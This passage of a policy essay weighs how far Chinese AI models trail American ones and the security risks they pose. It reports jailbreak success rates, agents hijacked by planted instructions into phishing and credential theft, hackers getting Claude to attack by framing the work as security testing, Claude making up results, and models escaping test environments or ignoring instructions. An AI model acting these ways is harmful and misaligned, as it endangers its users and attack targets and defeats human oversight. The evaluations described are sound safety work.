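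When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, it adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when the two are equal and higher when ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

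Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose study NDTV describes, also compared open-weight models with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a figure for cybersecurity alone in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 ECI points, on average |
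| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

Most of these figures are for open-weight models, which are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese AI because the best ones are Chinese. The figures would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company had a better closed model.

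The date of the measurement also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, simply because time had passed. The gap therefore looks smaller when measured on the day of a big Chinese release than when averaged over the year.

None of the estimates comes near the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

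### Why one model can look both close and far behind

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's own results seemed to support him. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, though it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

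A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, though better than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot had chosen which benchmarks to publish, and the government testers had looked at only one skill, so neither result settles how far behind K3 was overall.

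Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 96% to GPT-5.5's 99% on a mathematics contest. But on a private test that asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

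CAISI is an agency of a rival government, so its verdict deserves some suspicion. But it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to rule out errors in its own set-up. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen. I therefore expect the private tests to be the better guide to new work, and CAISI's estimate of eight months to be closer to the truth for V4 Pro than DeepSeek's two.

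In late October, Artificial Analysis made its main index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped down the table, and that by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the change was fair, because what matters now is whether a model can work alone for a long time on hard problems.

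The fall in rank makes Chinese models look further behind than they are, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have several models near the top. A Chinese model a few months behind can rank below ten American ones.

Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at about 3%. But V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on the mathematics contest and by 34 on the software test, so a 3% gap is hard to interpret without knowing what was tested.

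### Chips, money and people

Chinese developers get these results with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%.

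The gap between models is much smaller than those ratios suggest. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and Kimi K2 Thinking 145. The GPT-5 training figure is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with much less computation.

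China cannot yet make up the difference at home. One forecast had Huawei producing 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage could halve even if Huawei increased its output, because Nvidia is growing so fast.

Foreign chips have filled part of the gap, but few of the licensed H200s had arrived by July, and smugglers have probably brought in more chips than that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, compared with the 879,000 that the Commerce Department licensed.

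Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, one of China's best AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

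American companies have more money too. According to the Stanford figures in The Next Web, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though this leaves out government spending. China's advantage is cheap, plentiful electricity, which can partly make up for less efficient chips, but only once China has enough chips to use it.

The evidence on talent is mixed. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But the Stanford report found that the flow of AI talent into the United States had fallen by 89%. The United States still has the people who came earlier, so a smaller inflow would weaken it only gradually.

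### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

Distillation gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American compute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through over 16 million exchanges. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the total at 44.8 million or more. SCSP is a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after his national AI commission ended, and it shares the commission's worries about China. It still warns that the numbers are Anthropic's allegations, which outsiders have not verified.

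The alleged volume of distillation doesn't match the quality of the models. Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models, but the difference suggests that distillation isn't the main reason some Chinese developers do better than others.

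Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. That probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work, which might be one reason DeepSeek did so much worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, K3's weak cybersecurity results fit the accusation. The results could also be weak simply because Moonshot put more effort into other skills.

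Prominent American developers also base products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). They do so with permission, but borrowing in both directions makes it hard to say how much of either country's AI is its own.

### Have the chip controls worked?

The controls have very probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows by how much. Companies asked to ship almost four times as many chips to China as the Commerce Department licensed, so the controls left a lot of demand unmet. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap with American AI might be "actually widening". But some of the shortage would exist without American rules, because Chinese companies had less to spend than American ones and Beijing itself turned H200s away.

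Controls can also encourage Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI notes that a company short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several such methods. DW reports that chip restrictions led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built on "good enough" technology. That strategy has won them users abroad, a setback for people who wanted the controls to preserve American leadership.

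The controls have had a clearer effect on China's efforts to build up its chip industry than on the industry's output. CSIS found that they had sped up the drive for self-sufficiency, but a company expected to produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027 will not replace it soon. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and is much less sure about what happens after that. The controls probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers now, but they may leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

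Whether that is a good bargain depends on when AI becomes decisive and how much the controls achieve in the meantime. Even the more pessimistic forecasts for China are modest. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, only a month more than CAISI's estimate from April.

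### How quickly knowledge leaks

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 caught up in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is a guess.

A follower has several advantages. Once OpenAI had shown that this kind of reasoning worked, others knew where to put their effort. Researchers talk to one another and change jobs, and they can often reconstruct a method from scraps of public information. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months.

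Chinese developers were still catching up quickly in 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, both shorter lags than R1's. If an American lead is only a head start on knowledge that everyone will soon have, two to four months hardly justifies a policy that damages relations with China.

But leaks help a company follow the leader more than overtake it. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on training their final models. They would have little reason to do that if they could get all the important discoveries from their competitors.

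In commerce, a short lead may be worth even less. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and many customers don't need the best model. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

### Whether a lead grows by itself

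The argument that a lead compounds depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and it expected them to grow within a few years. By December, Qi thought AI-assisted research might be an important reason American companies were pulling away again.

If leads were already compounding, the gap in ability should be growing. On the ECI it was about 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025 and about 9 that November, according to SCSP. It averaged 8 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The gap has moved up and down with new releases, with no sign of steady growth by the summer. Kimi's low score on the harder Artificial Analysis index might be an early sign of such growth, but the tests changed at the same time.

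The frontier has sped up, though. The best American score rose by about 12 points between January and November 2025, from 142 to 154, and by another 20 points in the following year, when Fable 5.2 reached 174. A four-month lead is worth about 5 points at the first rate and nearly 7 at the second. An American lead could therefore get shorter in months while the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch's averages may already show this, since the lag was four months in early 2026, down from seven, while the gap in points was almost the same as in November 2025.

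Faster progress does not prove that AI is improving itself. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would speed up progress on its own.

Both arguments also depend on what American companies release. If a company kept its best model private for six months and used it for research, it would get the compounding gains while giving competitors very little to copy. Every estimate in the table would miss the company's lead, because they all compare models the public can use. The evidence that leads don't last comes from a period when companies usually sold their best models soon after making them, and it may be a poor guide if they stop.

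### What the lead would be worth in a slowdown

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argues that the present gap is the wrong number to use in Amodei's rule for how far American companies can slow down. The post divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, people and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If American companies slowed down, the American contribution would shrink too.

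Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is six months behind and half its progress depends on new American models. If American companies paused, China would advance at half its usual speed and take a year to catch up, rather than the six months it would take if all its progress were its own. American companies might therefore have more time for safety work than is usually estimated.

American companies might also have less time, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on sale, and repeating what someone else has done is easier than doing it first. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, though that matters more than the current lag for a government deciding how long its companies can safely wait. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want to tackle distillation first, because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to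 stop than most other routes.

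## What risks Chinese AI has shown in practice

A model that is months behind the frontier can still do harm. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assessed models from seven leading Chinese developers and concluded that the models could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. It wants governments to consider what Chinese AI can do as well as how far behind it is.

The evidence of harm varies in quality. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, test its safeguards and publish the results for others to check. Claims about state hacking usually depend on one company's investigation. Claims about the Chinese army are the hardest to check, because most of its projects are secret.

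### Hacking by the Chinese state

The best-known case involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

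AI mostly saved the hackers labour. Chinese state groups had been breaking into foreign networks for years without it, and this campaign relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. Claude also made up some results, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

Anthropic is a good source on how the hackers used Claude, because they used it through the company's own service. Its attribution to Beijing is less certain, since it published little of the evidence. The case shows a lot about what Chinese state hackers are willing to do, but nothing about the dangers of Chinese AI, since Claude is an American model. It also weakens the argument that an American lead offers protection, because a lead does not help much if the hackers can use the leading model.

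Chinese hacking groups now use Chinese models too. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, said in August 2026 that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, though DeepSeek's are popular. The increase may have other causes, such as more staff or new orders. If AI caused much of it, the hackers achieved that with models well behind the frontier.

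Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek's models to organise attacks on Asian organisations. Neither the hacker's language nor the choice of model is enough to show that the Chinese state was involved.

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because hackers who run them on their own computers leave no records with the developer, whereas Anthropic could study the 2025 campaign in its own records. Published cases therefore probably understate how much hackers use Chinese models.

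### The army and the police

Anthropic says the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This is a secondhand claim from an interested party. CNAS, which is also concerned about China, is more cautious. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, Chinese models are good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have kept the army from deploying them widely. Both accounts could be right if the army has bought and tried these models but doesn't yet depend on them. There is little public evidence that the models have changed what the army could do in a battle.

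The United States is also buying commercial AI for its armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December, Chhabra told the Senate it was critical to bring the best models from every American frontier laboratory into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He also warned about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which channels commercial technology to the army. A Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse its country's armed forces than an American one would. Even so, buying such models is normal for a major military power. The reason to worry more about China's purchases is what its government might do with a stronger army, above all to Taiwan, and judging that risk means assessing Chinese foreign policy more than AI.

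Repression in Xinjiang is the best documented of the Chinese state's uses of AI, and most of it predates the models now in dispute. Human Rights Watch described in 2019 how a central police system there pooled data from checkpoints, cameras and other sources, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Software helped the police recognise faces and search huge numbers of records, but they still needed many officers to question and detain people. This is strong evidence that the CCP will use AI for repression, but it shows little about what frontier models would add, because the CCP carried out this repression without them.

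Anthropic also says that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with such technology from American ones. His figures suggest that China was the larger supplier but far from the only one. They do not measure repression, because they only show who supplied the technology, and the buyers included democracies.

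### How easily Chinese models help with crimes

Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In September 2025 CAISI sent several models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work by an attacker. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details, so hijacking mainly endangers the people who use the model.

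The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had a political use for them. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded copies, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The tests therefore left out any extra filters on the company's own service, but this is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model because a criminal could download it too.

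Other developers' models also had weak safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that when Cisco tested several models in early 2025, its jailbreaks worked every time on DeepSeek's R1, 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and 36 to 96% of the time on the others.

DeepSeek does not seem to have fixed the problem. In *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but low-skill attacks got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time.

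An independent assessment in April 2026, which Anthropic cites, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Refusals matter because even older models have relevant knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, according to the translated CNAS report, though answering test questions is much easier than making a virus.

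Anthropic also says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results for those four kinds of weapons. That is a poor record, but the count covers only Chinese laboratories, so we can't tell from it how much better American ones were. A laboratory may also run tests it does not publish.

### Signs of improvement

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has done better than DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When a jailbreak had an effect, it often made the answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on agents built with GLM-5.2.

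But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, though the prompts stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3, released a month later, didn't refuse such work either, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Refusing would hinder security researchers, who do the same work to test their own systems. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

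An August 2026 article in Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak". That is fair to DeepSeek but too sweeping for GLM-5.2.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking. When it announced the model on 14 August, Zhipu said it would hold back the parameters for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen safeguards. It would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users, according to Baptista and Chen. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as a reason to delay an open release.

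Zhipu then published the parameters under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, make organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking. The delay gave Zhipu's security partners time to test the model, but it could not restrict anyone's use of the model afterwards. Screening and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

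GLM-5.3's safeguards did not hold up well either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and they chose the attacks. Users can also skip jailbreaks and remove the safeguards altogether for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the CCP (2026).

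According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This may last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user can remove a refusal and uncover the skill behind it, while a skill the model never learned is harder to recover. Someone with enough data and compute could still teach it. Others would also need to test the model to confirm Moonshot's account.

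### Who gains from open models

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

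The House committees conclude from GLM-5.3 that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But by their own account, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In July, UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, already shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 roughly fits that trend.

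Simulations can also exaggerate what a model could do to a well-run company. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. Many organisations have small, weakly defended networks, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack such networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

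Criminals may already be benefiting from Chinese AI. Over a few days in late September and early October, one or more attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If so, the attacker could have been almost anyone, and the model's origin is not evidence that Beijing was involved.

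Defenders can use the same models. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The security company Graphistry recommended the earlier GLM-5.2 for defensive work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, but organisations outside that programme had to look for another tool.

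The benefit to defenders depends on how fast they act. They have to fix a flaw on every machine, because an attacker can exploit any machine they miss. A large bank might manage that in days, but a small hospital with old equipment could take months. Open models that are very good at finding flaws could therefore help well-staffed organisations but hurt badly staffed ones.

### What American models have done

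American models have caused some of the most alarming incidents, including the attacks on outside systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has also escaped from a test environment, according to independent researchers cited in ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The number of disclosures is a poor basis for comparing the two countries, because more capable models can do more when they escape, and a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear to have more.

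These incidents still weaken one argument for the alarm. In the available tests, American models refuse criminals' requests more reliably than Chinese ones. But a model that refuses a criminal's request can still break the rules while carrying out a legitimate one, so better refusals do not by themselves show that American companies have their own AI under control.

Western models have also helped criminals. In an early analysis, *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, CSIS noted that hackers had used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to speed up attacks, but had not gained new capabilities. The finding about capabilities is now out of date for both American and Chinese models.

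### A lead, better defences or an agreement

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. A lead of four to seven months is long enough for defenders to fix a lot of important software, but only if they use the time.

A longer American lead in AI would have done little to stop most of these attacks. The state groups that TeamT5 tracked used models well behind the frontier, and the 2025 campaign used a frontier model. Organisations need to fix vulnerabilities faster and improve their monitoring to defend against both, and American companies need to know who is using their most capable models. These measures also work against criminals of any nationality, and they are useful whatever China's intentions are.

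A lead in military AI may help deter an attack, but it will not prevent an accident. Trump and Xi's understanding about human involvement is meant to reduce the risk of accidents. Bessent described it as meaning that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A single drone that fired on its own could start a crisis without being part of a major operation, so the understanding may not cover it.

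Repression inside China is the hardest of these problems for other governments to influence. The CCP wants surveillance, so it has no reason to give it up in negotiations, and computer security abroad does not protect people in Xinjiang. Withholding chips is one of the few options other governments have.

Chinese developers and officials decide whether to release China's open-weight models, so limiting the risks requires some form of agreement, or at least persuasion. An American lead in AI would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that could help someone make a virus. Beijing also has reasons to be careful, since criminals can use the same models to attack Chinese banks and hospitals. The export controls it proposed in October include a ban on AI technology that generates malicious software. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that researchers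 already saw China weighing the security risks of open models against their benefits for innovation. Any limits would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

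## What happens when a rival is feared too much or too little

Chinese and American leaders each decide what to build, buy and release partly by guessing what the other country will do. An American policy can therefore change the danger it responds to. If American leaders fear China too much, they may frighten it into the behaviour they wanted to prevent. If they fear it too little, China may take advantage of their restraint. Political scientists have studied both mistakes since the Cold War.

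### How precautions become threats

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the best-known account of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions threaten another, even if neither wants to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders said it could only be meant for attack. Jervis thinks they were partly right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but they often overlooked the threat that their own navy posed to Germany.

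Leaders make the dilemma worse when they assume that other countries know they mean no harm. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson applied a proverb to any country that felt threatened by the treaty: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. Americans who treat China's complaints about chip controls as proof of its ambitions make the same mistake, because China would also complain if it only wanted to protect itself.

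In a 1976 book, Jervis described two ways governments misjudge each other. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival to make it behave better, but the rival is mainly afraid and becomes more hostile. The government concludes that it was too gentle and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to calm a rival that is actually ambitious. The rival takes them as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may not believe the government when it later stands firm.

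MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes on the book, lists conditions that favour threats or concessions. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, or when it wants resources that would help it take more later.

For AI, these conditions conflict. China is strong, which counts against concessions. Advanced chips could also help it take more later, since a government with more computing power might raise its aims. But Beijing plainly considers its wish for advanced technology legitimate, so it will probably see a refusal to sell chips as hostile, whatever the reason.

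Better information would not end every spiral. Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that a state may threaten others knowingly because it sees no other way to protect itself. Ferguson calls China's insecurity about the American lead in AI "rational". He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and fears that Xi might act first if he expected an American cyberattack. If Chinese leaders are afraid of what American AI can do, friendlier speeches will not reassure them much.

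People who understand the security dilemma can also see it where it does not exist. In the 1930s, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started, British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances that they could settle. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but it was disastrous against Hitler.

### A race in which caution costs speed

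*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer will give up to win a race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

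A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − L. It then has two options:

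- **Cut corners and win.** Its AI works with a probability just under s − L, so that is also its expected payoff.
- **Let the leader win.** Its expected payoff is s × (1 − e).

The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as s − L is at most s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ L / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of L / e, capped at 1.

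| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If enmity doubles, the leader is half as safe unless its lead also doubles. This supports both people who want a larger American lead and people who want less enmity. But one policy can affect both the lead and the enmity. If chip controls doubled both, AI would be no safer than before.

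Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but their calculation uses only the follower's. So while the United States leads, only China's enmity matters, meaning how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. In this model, American alarm makes AI more dangerous only if it increases that fear, as talk of "global dominance" might. If China took the lead, American fear would matter instead.

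The model suggests that Amodei's rule, that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, is too strict if the rival is less afraid of losing than of a disaster. The model measures a lead as a share of the advantage that a team could gain by dropping every precaution. At an enmity of 1, when the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the rule is right, because the leader's safety equals its lead and its precautions slow it down by exactly that much. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can slow down by twice its lead, because the follower would rather see a fairly safe rival win than win with a much more dangerous system of its own.

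How much safety a lead allows also depends on how long the precautions take, which nobody knows. A four-month lead would leave time for all of them, even at an enmity of 1, if complete safety took four months, but for only a twelfth of them if it took four years.

More competitors make the race more dangerous when everyone can see who is ahead, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average chance of disaster of 80% with two teams and 90% with five. Ignorance can help, since the chance with two teams falls to 70% when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. But the researchers warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

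These percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China. The model has a single race with one winner, and no one can catch up afterwards. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more useful. The teams cannot sign an agreement to slow down together, and they know exactly how risky their choices are, whereas real developers disagree about this and may be overconfident.

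The model also cannot show whether the enmity is justified. If a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, Americans who think so are right, and the extra risk they accept comes from a real conflict of interests. If they overestimate the harm, they may take risks to avoid an outcome they could have tolerated.

### How much trust does restraint need?

Two governments that could agree to slow down still have to decide whether to trust each other. Jervis uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing.

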